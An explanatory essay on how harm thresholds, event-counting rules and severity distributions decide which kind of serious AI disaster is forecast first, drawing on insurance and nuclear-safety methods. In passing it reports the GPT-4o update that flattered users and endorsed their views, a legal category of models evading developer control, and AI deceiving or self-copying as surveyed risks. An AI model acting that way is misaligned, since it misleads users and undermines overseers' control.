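# How frequency and severity decide which kind of serious AI disaster is forecast to come first

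## Why the size of harm that counts changes the prediction

Forecasts of the first serious AI disaster try to predict the setting in which AI will first do large-scale harm. The usual candidates are consumer chatbots, software run by AI agents (systems that take actions in a loop, such as sending emails or running commands, without a person taking each step), critical infrastructure such as power grids, and biological weapons. Forecasters disagree about which will come first. Some of that disagreement is about AI, but a good deal of it is about how many people must die, or how much money must be lost, for a disaster to count as serious.

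In *The first big AI disaster is yet to happen* (June 2025), the software engineer Sean Goedecke bet that a government or company would connect an AI agent to a debt-recovery, healthcare or landlord system, and that the agent would wrongly hassle people, deny them coverage or evict them. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) most often expected cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who put weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe risks of the next five years.

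All three predictions could turn out right, because the forecasters had different sizes of harm in mind. Goedecke sets no minimum, and the historical "firsts" he starts from range from an air crash that killed twelve passengers to a railway fire that killed at least fifty people. The Institute asked about 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Saeri and colleagues reserved "catastrophic" for harms such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and classed 1 to 99 casualties as "substantial". The two surveys therefore use the same dollar figure, but their death thresholds differ by a factor of 20,000. A benefits system that drove a dozen people to suicide would match the toll of Goedecke's air crash but fall well short of the Institute's threshold.

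### Frequency, severity and exceedance rate

Car and plane crashes show how the size of harm that counts can change the prediction. In the United States in 1969, motor vehicles killed 55,791 people and air travel killed 1,778, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Someone died on the road about every nine and a half minutes, so the next travel death would obviously have involved a car. But the next crash to kill fifty people would almost certainly have involved a plane, because planes, unlike cars, can hold that many people.

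A *domain* is a setting in which harm arises, such as road travel or air travel. An *event* is a set of harms that the forecaster counts as one occurrence under a stated rule. For travel the rule is easy (everyone who dies in one crash), but for AI it often won't be. *Frequency* is the number of harmful events of any size that a domain produces in a year, and *severity* is the size of one event, in deaths or dollars. The *threshold* is the smallest severity that the forecaster counts as serious. The *exceedance rate* is the expected number of serious events a year, which equals the frequency multiplied by the share of events at or above the threshold.

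Suppose, using invented numbers, that roads produce 50,000 fatal crashes a year and that one in ten million of them kills fifty or more people. The exceedance rate at fifty deaths is then 50,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.005 a year, or an average of one such crash every two centuries. Suppose also that flying produces 500 fatal crashes a year and that one in 250 kills fifty or more, which gives a rate of two a year. Raising the threshold from one death to fifty therefore turns a 100-to-1 lead for roads into a 400-to-1 lead for flying. If events arrive independently and at steady rates, the chance that the first serious event comes from a given domain is that domain's share of the sum of all domains' exceedance rates. A new threshold that changes which domain has the highest rate therefore also changes which domain is most likely to come first.

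The Institute's forecasters gave very different probabilities depending on how much harm an event had to cause. The median expert gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. For an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, the median was 1% if AI progresses slowly and 5% if it progresses rapidly.

Chatbots may well be roughly like the cars in the crash example, and a biological weapon like the plane. Goedecke mentions suicides among users of chatbot sites, which are terrible and mostly happen one at a time. The comparison is a claim about how often each domain does harm and how its harms vary in size, so it needs numbers for both.

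### How fast large events thin out

The crash example depended on the share of events that reach fifty deaths. The shape of the severity distribution determines how quickly such a share falls as the threshold rises. Everyday intuition about these shapes comes mostly from things like human height. The physicist M. E. J. Newman points out in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* that the tallest adult man on record was only 4.8 times the height of the shortest, while the largest American city has at least 150,000 times the population of the smallest town. City sizes roughly follow a *power law*, and Newman lists earthquakes and wars among the many other quantities that seem to.

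The simplest power law for severities is the Pareto distribution, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto:

share of events of size x or larger = (x/m)^(−alpha)

Here m is the smallest size counted, and alpha, the *tail exponent*, sets how quickly events become rarer as size increases. With alpha = 2, the share of events at least ten times the minimum size (x/m = 10) is 10^(−2), or one in a hundred. With alpha = 0.5, it is 10^(−0.5), about 0.32, or nearly one in three. Each further tenfold increase in size multiplies the share by the same factor, so even a modest difference in alpha greatly changes the share of very large events.

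| Size of event, as a multiple of the minimum | alpha = 2 | alpha = 1 | alpha = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | about 1 in 3 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 |

All three columns show distributions with *heavy tails*, meaning that very large events are rare, but far less rare than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. This is true even of alpha = 2, the lightest of the three. Suppose each event kills at least one person and the average is two. If the deaths beyond the first follow an exponential distribution, about 1 in 10^43 events kills a hundred or more people. Under the power law with alpha = 2, which has the same average, 1 in 10,000 does.

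A frequent domain can lose its lead as the threshold rises, either because its events have a hard limit on size, as with cars, or because they have a higher alpha than the events of a rarer domain. In either case there can be a *crossover threshold*, a severity at which the two domains have equal exceedance rates and above which the rarer domain is predicted to come first.

Newman's alpha is one higher than the tail exponent used here, because it is the exponent of the probability density, the curve that gives the relative likelihood of each exact size. He reports that most power laws in nature have a density exponent between 2 and 3, which means a tail exponent between 1 and 2. Putting a density exponent of 2.5 into the formula above by mistake would make an event ten times larger appear about 316 times rarer, when the correct figure is about 32. Newman also notes that many quantities follow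 a power law only in their upper range, so m is the size at which the law starts to hold, and smaller harms need a separate description.

### Infinite averages and real limits

A heavy enough tail also makes the average infinite. *Complex systems approach to natural language*, a 2024 review, calculates that the 80-20 rule, under which a fifth of the cases hold four fifths of the total, corresponds to a density exponent of about 2.16, or a tail exponent (alpha) of about 1.16. At lower values of alpha, the total is even more lopsided. The mathematical supplement to *Anomalous Platelet Transport & Fat-Tailed Distributions* (2020), a paper about blood cells, shows that the mean is infinite when alpha is 1 or less and the variance is infinite when alpha is 2 or less. When the mean is infinite, each event is still finite, but the average of the events so far never settles down, because sooner or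 later an event arrives that is large enough to pull it up again.

No AI disaster can kill more people than there are. Newman's cities have a similar limit, because 2,700 cities in a country of 300 million people cannot average more than about 110,000 inhabitants, whatever the exponent. Such a limit makes the mean finite again, but the mean is still hard to estimate because it now depends on where the limit is.

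Suppose alpha is 0.5, the smallest event kills one person, and any event the formula puts above a million deaths is counted as exactly a million. The median event kills four people. The average event kills about 2,000, and half of that average comes from the one event in a thousand that reaches the limit. Raising the limit to eight billion, roughly everyone alive, increases the average to about 179,000 but leaves the median at four. With alpha = 2, the average is about two deaths under either limit. So for a domain with a low alpha, a long record of small incidents may carry very little information about the average harm. With the limit at a million, a record of a hundred events would, about nine times in ten, include none of the million-death events that account for half the average.

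### Insurance and nuclear safety

Insurers separated the frequency of claims from their severity long before anyone needed to do the same for AI. In his 1903 doctoral thesis, the Swedish actuary Filip Lundberg described an insurer's total claims using what mathematicians now call a compound Poisson process (Englund and Martin-Löf, *Lundberg, Ernest Filip Oskar*). Claims arrive at random at some average rate, each claim has a random size, and the year's total is their sum. The rate and the sizes can change separately. If an insurer doubles its customers, it will get roughly twice as many claims, but the typical claim need not grow. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, makes a related distinction for AI, proposing that an insurance mandate for frontier developers should focus on catastrophic risks rather than routine ones.

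Nuclear engineers also separated the probability of accidents from their severity, though they had almost no accidents to count. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes a 1957 American study, WASH-740, which estimated that a bad reactor accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. The study's weakness was its probability figure, which the Atomic Energy Commission took from a poll of experts while admitting that nobody knew the true one. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer proposed assessing the whole range of possible accidents by their probability and consequences. He drew a line on a graph of probability against consequences to mark the highest acceptable risk for a reactor design or site. He bent the line to set a stricter limit on the largest accidents, because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than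 many small ones.

The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, made the comparison with *frequency-consequence curves*. These show the exceedance rate at every threshold, with the number of deaths on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of events at least that deadly on the vertical axis. The study plotted a hundred reactors alongside plane crashes, fires, dam failures and earthquakes, starting at around ten deaths. Car crashes killed more people than any other kind of accident in the study's own table, but Rasmussen's team left them off the curves because it had no data on rare, very large ones. A note underneath gave their yearly total of about 50,000 deaths.

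Critics attacked the study's risk comparisons, its data and some of its calculations, and Wellock reports that the Commission partially rejected it in 1979. Its standing recovered later because it had identified weaknesses that led to the Three Mile Island accident. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a later report from Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, uses the same kind of curve to compare fatal rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. In *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, Lindell warned that people sometimes mistake a boundary like Farmer's, which marks the risks that a regulator will not accept, for a description of how probable accidents are.

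### First, most harmful in expectation, and worst

With a curve for each domain, a forecaster can ask which domain will reach the threshold first, which has the highest expected harm, and which could cause the most harm in the worst case. People often confuse these questions, but each can have a different answer.

Take cars, planes and reactors in the America of 1969, with a threshold of fifty deaths. Air travel was the likeliest to reach it first. Road travel did the most harm in expectation, with about 31 times as many deaths as air travel. The worst single accident arguably belonged to reactors, since the 3,400 deaths in WASH-740 come to nearly twice the toll of a whole year of flying. ("Arguably" because Rasmussen's team thought that earlier studies had deliberately maximised their estimates.)

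To predict which domain will have the first serious disaster, a forecaster needs only the height of each domain's curve at the threshold. The largest possible event in a domain could kill a thousand people or a billion without changing the prediction, as long as the threshold is below both. Calculating expected harm requires the whole curve. Okrent (1975) writes the expected release of radioactivity as a sum over accidents of every size, each size multiplied by its frequency, and the same sum works for deaths. When alpha is 1 or less, most of that sum can come from events near the upper limit, and few forecasters have any data on those events. A later report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission included frequency-consequence curves for most of the hazards it compared, but it gave only estimated averages for power generation because no catastrophes had yet occurred there.

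The worst case can be described without estimating its probability, so it is a poor guide to the other two questions. Stephen Hanauer, the government adviser who recruited Rasmussen, warned beforehand that consequences without probabilities "would be another WASH-740 with the risk still unquantified".

The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave "dangerous capabilities" (such as AI systems able to deceive, design weapons or copy themselves) and "competitive dynamics" (developers or states racing one another) the same mean severity, 3.49 on a five-point scale. Yet they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 16.6% for competitive dynamics. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the gap may not amount to much, and an average of severity ratings cannot be turned into an expected number of deaths. Still, two risks can have the same average severity but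 different chances of catastrophe. Neither measure shows which disaster would come first. The survey's high ranking of weapons and cyberattacks is therefore weak evidence against Goedecke's guess about a runaway debt-collection agent, which could happen many times before any disaster on the scale of a million deaths.

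## Defining a serious disaster: threshold, unit and event

Lawmakers and forecasters have set minimum levels of harm for a serious AI disaster, ranging from one death to more than a million. Most of them also set an alternative minimum in dollars. These minimums, the causes a definition accepts and its rule for counting events all affect which domain is forecast to have a serious disaster first, so a forecaster needs to settle them before estimating anything.

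### Thresholds in law and in forecasts

The European Union has the lowest threshold. Under the EU AI Act, an incident is "serious" if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to one person's death or to serious harm to one person's health (European Commission, *Article 3*). Serious harm to property or the environment also qualifies, as do breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and none of these criteria includes a dollar figure.

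*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries), defines a "serious AI incident" in nearly the same words. It also proposes a higher category, "AI disaster", for a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. This category draws on United Nations and Red Cross definitions of disaster and sets no numerical threshold. Twenty deaths might overwhelm a remote town but barely disturb a city of ten million, so two forecasters could agree on what happened and still disagree on whether it was a disaster.

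California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a numerical threshold. It concerns the risk that a frontier model (one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations) will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Because serious injuries count, an event could qualify without killing anyone. The law also requires developers to report any loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person, so "a serious incident under California law" could refer to either threshold.

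New York's RAISE Act originally covered events that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, according to TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts the figures in California's SB 53, "more than fifty people" and "more than one billion dollars." Governor Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and they take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

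Forecasters' thresholds vary more widely. The question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, sets the minimum at 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage. A companion question has the same wording but requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The table below adds the question that the Forecasting Research Institute put to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) and the top level of the scale used by Saeri and colleagues, which MIT FutureTech has published in full.

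| Definition | Minimum deaths | Minimum dollars | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, serious incident | 1 | no figure | none |
| OECD, AI disaster | no figure | no figure | none |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | more than 50, counting serious injuries | more than $1 billion | about $20 million |
| Metaculus, lower question | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Metaculus, higher question | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
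| LEAP panel | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| MIT FutureTech, top level | more than 1 million | $100 billion | about $100,000 |

### Dollars per death

The last column is the dollar minimum divided by the death minimum. It isn't a price on human life, because an event can meet either minimum without anyone trading deaths for dollars. It only shows how hard one minimum is to reach compared with the other. (For comparison, the US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at roughly $13 million when it assesses safety rules.)

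If a typical event in a domain causes fewer dollars of damage per death than the ratio of the dollar minimum to the death minimum, a larger event of the same kind would reach the death minimum first. For example, an air crash that killed 150 people and destroyed $300 million of property would cost $2 million per death. That is below every ratio in the table except MIT's, so under the other definitions a larger air disaster with the same losses per death would reach the death minimum first. A cyberattack that costs billions and kills nobody can qualify only through the dollar minimum.

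A low dollar minimum therefore favours software and cyber losses, and a low death minimum favours transport, military and infrastructure events. The White House put the damage from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that spread through company networks worldwide, at about $10 billion, ten times the dollar minimum in the lower Metaculus question. To count for LEAP, a purely financial cyberattack would have to cause ten times as much damage as NotPetya, while a crash would need to cause only fifty deaths.

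The LEAP forecasters nonetheless put cyberattacks in their top group of likely causes, ahead of military systems. They put transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon in a lower tier. They may expect cyberattacks that kill people, for instance by shutting down hospitals or power grids. They may also have paid little attention to how far apart the two minimums were.

The death minimum hardly matters at the top of the MIT scale, because a disaster that killed a million people would almost certainly cost more than $100 billion. The lower levels balance deaths and money differently. "Substantial" harm starts at one casualty or $1 million, and "severe" harm at about a hundred deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death in both cases. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion fall into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The scale covers ten categories of harm,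 and an event is rated at the highest level that applies, so a "total surveillance state" would be catastrophic even if it caused no deaths or financial losses.

The following invented events show how the definitions differ on size alone.

| Invented event | SB 53 | Metaculus, lower | LEAP | Metaculus, higher | MIT FutureTech, top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software outage: no deaths, $5 billion | yes | yes | no | no | no |
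| Industrial accident: 60 deaths, $600 million | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Air crash: 150 deaths, $300 million | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cyberattack: no deaths, $150 billion | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Disease outbreak: 20,000 deaths, $50 billion | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

The cyberattack qualifies at the top of the MIT scale but not under the higher Metaculus question, and the reverse is true of the outbreak. Which of the two is stricter therefore depends on the domain.

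The industrial accident narrowly misses both minimums in the lower Metaculus question, though most people would probably think it worse than a billion-dollar software failure. On Manifold, where users bet play money on predictions, the question *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* avoids this problem by adding the two kinds of harm together, but this requires the forecaster to put a dollar value on a life. Each death counts as $10 million, so 60 deaths and $600 million in damage come to $1.2 billion, which is enough to qualify.

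A dollar threshold also needs to specify which losses count and which year's dollars are used. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of GDP if it set off an economic slowdown. Counting knock-on losses could therefore make a forecaster's figure tens of times larger than counting only direct damage. SB 53 covers damage to tangible or intangible property, while the Metaculus questions cover "economic damage" in 2021 dollars, and $1 billion in 2021 is roughly $1.2 billion now. The Manifold question generally excludes stock-market swings, including crashes that soon reverse.

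### Which causes count

An event can be large enough and still not qualify, because the definitions also differ in how AI must have been involved. The EU and OECD wordings are the loosest, since it is enough that the system led to the harm "indirectly". Under SB 53 a frontier model must "materially contribute", and it must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
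- by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- by evading the control of its developer or user

The Metaculus questions are probably the strictest. According to *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a post on the forum LessWrong, their criteria require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. Disasters that a human ordered don't count, nor do those caused by human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system.

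A clause like this can exclude a whole domain. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model's expert advice to make a pathogen that kills thousands of people. The attack would fall within SB 53 and the OECD definition. It would not count on Metaculus, because the AI did what its users wanted. On Manifold, it would not count if the model had only been a research assistant, but it would if a human had told the AI to cause the disaster and left the planning to it. The LEAP forecasters named deliberate weaponisation as a possible source, so they apparently thought it eligible. Anyone who combines a Metaculus threshold with LEAP's list of domains is estimating the chance that biological weapons come first under a rule that excludes them.

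A strict reading of the negligence clause might also exclude most accidents. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, somebody had probably given it too much access or failed to watch it.

Human review can also decide whether a disaster is blamed on AI. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, which copies a question by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, requires the AI to be the "primary cause", meaning roughly that it is legally or morally at fault. Deaths from a bridge collapse count if an AI system designed the bridge and nobody reviewed it, but not if a human engineer who knew that the system makes mistakes signed off on the design. Under this rule, disasters involving agents are more likely to count than those involving chatbots, because a chatbot usually advises a person who then acts. Goedecke chose agents partly for this reason. He considered an AI-encouraged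 mass shooting and AI-written public policy, but doubted how far either could be attributed to the model when a human had made the final decision. A forecaster with a looser rule on causes could therefore accept all his facts and choose a different domain.

### One event or many

Almost any rule for counting events gives the same count for a plane crash, but not for consumer harms, which affect many people in many places over months or years. SB 53 requires a "single incident" but doesn't define the phrase. The OECD wording covers an "event, circumstance or series of events", which Perset and Aranda chose so that smaller incidents could together count as a serious one.

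A fleet of self-driving cars that kills two people a day in separate crashes, and never more than four in one crash, would be counted differently in three forecasting questions. In Carlini's question, everything within three days counts together, including all deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault, so the fleet would produce events of about six deaths. In Manifold's $1 billion question, damage from separate incidents can't be added up, so the largest event would be four deaths. In another Manifold question, with a threshold of 1,000 deaths, a fleet's deaths accumulate over time, so this one would reach the threshold after 500 days. The deaths would count even if the cars were safer than human drivers, provided that the AI was to blame for them.

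Merging harms into larger events leaves the total harm unchanged. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 120 people die by suicide over two years after conversations with one company's chatbot, spread evenly over time and across four versions of the model. Frequency times average severity is 60 deaths a year under any rule for grouping the deaths into events, but the exceedance rate at a threshold of 100 deaths depends on which rule is used.

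| What counts as one event | Largest event | Reaches 100 deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Each death | 1 | no |
| All deaths within three days | 1 | no |
| All deaths linked to one model version | 30 | no |
| All deaths linked to one company's chatbot | 120 | yes |

Consumer products can therefore move from last place to first solely because the rule for counting events changes. However, if the broadest rule counts everything a company's chatbot does as one event, then to be consistent it should also count everything a carmaker's vehicles do as one event. The forecast then becomes a comparison of running totals, in which frequent harms will usually come first.

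The $1 billion question on Manifold has this problem. It excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents, yet its examples of qualifying incidents include a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves. (At $10 million per death, 100 deaths come to exactly $1 billion.) The example is consistent with the exclusion if all 100 people act at once, as members of a cult might. But if 100 separate suicides count as a single incident because one chatbot caused them, the exclusion rules out very little. Two people who expect the same future could therefore bet on opposite sides of the question.

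A slow disaster can be dated from when it starts or from when it reaches the threshold, and the choice can change which disaster comes first. Suppose the threshold is 100 deaths, and a chatbot is linked to its first death in 2027 and its hundredth in 2029. If a plane crash kills 100 people in 2028, the chatbot disaster comes first by starting date, but the crash is first to reach the threshold. Using the threshold date is probably better for forecasting, because nobody can know in 2027 that the chatbot deaths will reach 100.

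### The sycophancy update and Robodebt

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and too ready to endorse whatever users said. The company began to withdraw it after about three days. This can reasonably be counted as one event, because one company made one change to one model, with a clear beginning and end. If 100 users had died because of it, their deaths would be one event under a rule based on common cause and 100 events under a rule based on victims. Carlini's three-day rule would probably split the deaths into several events, since a person whom the model had encouraged to stop taking medication might die weeks later.

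Nobody has established a death toll to which any of these rules could apply. Goedecke thought the update could plausibly have contributed to violence but knew of no specific cases. It would also be easy to count deaths to which the update did not contribute. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users at the time. At the worldwide suicide rate of about nine per 100,000 people a year, around 370 of them would die by suicide in any three days, whatever the model did. A definition therefore has to require evidence that the AI contributed to the deaths, beyond the fact that the people had recently used it.

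Robodebt, the Australian scheme on which Goedecke modelled his prediction, is better documented. The government took welfare recipients' yearly incomes from tax data, spread them evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded repayment from anyone whose benefits looked too high as a result. People who had worked for half the year and properly claimed benefits in the other half appeared to owe money. In 2021 an Australian federal judge said the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion in debts from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of that sum.

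Counted as one event, Robodebt is close to several thresholds. The debts demanded total roughly US$1.3 billion, enough to meet a $1 billion minimum, but only about US$560 million was collected. Goedecke notes that the number of suicides is disputed and puts it at no fewer than three, plausibly in the tens or hundreds, and probably below 2,000. That range includes thresholds of both 50 and 100 deaths. If each victim is counted as a separate event, Robodebt was 433,000 events of about US$3,000 each, and each financial loss is far below any threshold.

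The common cause again supports counting Robodebt as one event, because officials applied the same faulty formula to everyone. But Robodebt wasn't an early AI disaster. Under the EU definition, an AI system has to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and Robodebt applied a fixed rule that divided yearly income by 26. It does show how a forecaster would have to count such a disaster if an AI agent did the same work.

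### How insurers count events

Insurers have argued for decades about when several losses count as one. A policy may limit the payment for each loss, so it normally has an *aggregation clause* that sets the rule. When two planes hit the two towers of the World Trade Center on September 11, 2001, the leaseholder had cover of about $3.5 billion per occurrence, so the payout depended on whether the attacks counted as one occurrence or two. Juries found one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, because their contracts were worded differently.

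Reinsurers, who insure other insurers, often add an *hours clause*, which counts all the losses from one storm within a set period as one event. The period is typically 72 hours, which happens to match Carlini's three days. For earthquakes and floods, it is often 168 hours. The insurer making the claim can usually choose when the period starts.

Tests of time and place work well for storms because the damage happens during the storm. Trout and colleagues argue that these tests work poorly for digital harms and suggest that AI policies may need to state directly what makes separate losses count as one. For instance, a policy could specify whether losses from similar hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) count as one loss if they come from the same bad dataset. This could matter a great deal because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together have over 80% of the market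 for supplying foundation models to businesses, so a single defect could cause losses at many firms that have no other connection.

One workable rule for a forecast would count all the harms from one defect in one version of a system as one event, as long as each occurred within, say, a year of the victim's exposure. The sycophancy update would be one event. The self-driving fleet's unrelated crashes would stay separate, but if a faulty update made thousands of cars ignore red lights, the resulting crashes would count together. Applying the rule requires identifying the defect, which is often hard with neural networks, so an hours clause is still useful as a fallback.

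### Has the threshold already been crossed?

Before predicting the first event, a forecaster should check that it hasn't already happened. If the threshold is one death, it had happened by March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. The EU AI Act didn't exist yet, but anyone who applies its threshold now has to conclude that the first disaster was in transport, or was something earlier, and has nothing left to forecast. Herzberg's death would probably not count under a definition that excludes human negligence, because the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

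With a threshold of a hundred deaths, whether an event counts as an AI disaster can depend on the definition of AI. Faulty flight-control software contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. Each crash would meet the threshold on its own, but the software followed fixed rules, so it would fall outside the EU definition, and Manifold explicitly excludes traditional software bugs. The crashes might well have qualified if a neural network had been making the same decisions.

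Military targeting is the strongest candidate. In October 2023 an Israeli air strike on Jabalia, in Gaza, killed the Hamas commander Ibrahim Biari and, according to the monitoring group Airwars, more than 125 civilians. The New York Times reported in April 2025, citing Israeli and American officials, that Israeli intelligence had used an AI tool for analysing phone calls to help find him. The strike and its death toll are well documented, but the tool's contribution is less clear because it reportedly gave only an approximate location, and officers decided to strike.

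The facts about another Israeli system, Lavender, are disputed. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024, citing interviews with intelligence officers, that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Even if the magazine's account is right, it doesn't give a death toll for any single strike, so Lavender's use would count as a mass-casualty event only under a rule that counted a whole campaign as one event.

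If the reporting on Jabalia is accurate, the strike would probably satisfy the OECD's wording on causes, because the use of an AI system led indirectly to the deaths. With that wording and a minimum of 50 or 100 deaths, the first serious AI disaster would be a military one in 2023. Most of the other definitions would exclude it. Metaculus requires a malfunction, and the $1 billion question on Manifold covers only strikes that the operators didn't intend. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used solely for military purposes, and SB 53 concerns frontier models and exempts lawful activity by the US federal government. It is less clear whether LEAP's definition would include the strike. Its forecasters listed "AI-assisted military systems" among the likely causes, but they presumably had something more autonomous in mind, because a median of 62% by 2050 would be oddly low if strikes like Jabalia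 counted.

It can also be unclear whether an AI system contributed to a mass shooting. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI has confirmed that it banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content and did not alert the police at the time. Lawsuits allege that the company shares responsibility. It is still disputed whether the conversations with ChatGPT made the attack more likely or only showed that it was coming. Eight deaths are far below fifty, so the answer doesn't matter for most thresholds. It matters a great deal for whether the attack meets a one-death threshold with the EU's wording, "directly or indirectly", though Herzberg's death would still have met that threshold earlier.

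A forecaster who finds that the threshold has already been crossed can raise it, exclude the domain where it was crossed, or forecast the next event. Any of these is fine if the forecaster says so. If the forecaster excluded military uses without mentioning it, the result would look like a finding about AI when it only reflected a choice about scope.

### A checklist for a usable definition

1. Give the minimum in deaths and in dollars, and state whether serious injuries count. Make clear whether either minimum is enough or whether the harms add up, then calculate the dollars per death to see which domains the definition favours.
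2. Specify which losses the dollars cover (property, direct costs or knock-on effects) and which year's prices apply.
3. Define AI narrowly enough to decide cases like Robodebt and the 737 MAX.
4. State how closely the AI must have caused the harm, and whether misuse, military use and human negligence are in or out. Then check that every domain in the forecast can still qualify.
5. Write down what unites separate harms into one event, with a time limit, and apply the same rule to every domain.
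6. Decide whether to count all the deaths an AI system causes or only those beyond what the people or machines it replaced would have caused.
7. Date a slow event by the day it reaches the threshold.
8. Name who will decide disputed cases, on what evidence and by what deadline.
9. Try the definition on past cases, including one that should clearly qualify on everything but size, and confirm that nothing has met it already.

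## Calculating which domain reaches the threshold first

A forecaster who has fixed a threshold and a rule for counting events can calculate which domain will probably have the first serious disaster. Statisticians call this a problem of *competing risks*. Birnbaum (1979), in *On the Mathematics of Competing Risks*, traces the subject to Daniel Bernoulli, who asked in the eighteenth century how many more people would survive to each age if nobody died of smallpox. Causes of death are competing risks because a person dies of whichever comes first. An AI disaster in one domain doesn't rule out later disasters in others, but only one can be the first.

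The whole calculation uses two invented domains. Domain A, which loosely resembles consumer products, has 100 events a year that kill at least one person, and their severities follow the Pareto law with alpha = 2. Domain B, which loosely resembles biological weapons, averages one such event every ten years (0.1 a year), and its alpha is 0.5.

### Events that arrive at random

The simplest model of either domain is a *Poisson process*, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. The chance of an event in any short period is the rate multiplied by the length of the period. At 0.01 events a year, the chance in any given week is about 1 in 5,200. The chance of no event in t years is exp(−rate × t), so at the same rate the chance of a century without an event is 37%.

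In a Poisson process, the time already waited doesn't change how long the remaining wait will be on average. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Poisson Processes*, a chapter of course notes, explains this with the example of a bus. If buses come exactly every 16 minutes, someone who has waited 15 minutes will board within a minute. If buses arrive as a Poisson process, that person's remaining wait is as long on average as it was at the start. Likewise, ten years without a disaster in domain B don't make one overdue. A forecaster who was unsure of B's rate should lower the estimate after those ten years, much as a passenger who has waited a long time should begin to suspect a breakdown.

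The course notes also give a reason to expect the model to work tolerably well for a domain like A. When many independent sources each produce events rarely, their combined events come close to a Poisson process, even if the individual sources don't follow one. Thousands of separate products with unrelated faults would fit this description, but products built on the same foundation model might not, because they could share faults.

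If the size of each event doesn't depend on its timing or on the other events, the ones that reach the threshold form a Poisson process of their own. Its rate is the exceedance rate, which for a Pareto domain is

exceedance rate = frequency × (threshold/m)^(−alpha)

Here m, the smallest size counted, is one death. At a threshold of ten deaths, A's exceedance rate is 100 × 10^(−2) = 1 a year, and B's is 0.1 × 10^(−0.5), or about 0.032 a year.

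### The first-domain formula

For A to come first at a particular moment, no domain can have had a serious event before then, and A must have one at that moment. Write r_A for A's exceedance rate and R for the sum of every domain's exceedance rate. If the domains are independent, their separate chances of staying quiet multiply, so the chance that none of them has had a serious event by time t is exp(−R × t). The chance that A has one in the next instant, of length dt, is r_A × dt. Multiplying these two chances and adding up the results for every possible t, from now onwards, gives

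chance that A comes first = ∫ r_A × exp(−R × t) dt = r_A / R

The forecaster can also get this result without calculus by merging the serious events of all domains into one stream. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that each event in the merged stream, including the first, comes from domain A with probability r_A/R, regardless of its date or the events before it.

The expected wait for the first serious event, from any domain, is 1/R. In the example, the formula gives the following results.

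| Threshold | A's exceedance rate, per year | B's exceedance rate, per year | A comes first | B comes first | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 deaths | 1 | 0.032 | 97% | 3% | about 1 year |
| 100 deaths | 0.01 | 0.01 | 50% | 50% | 50 years |
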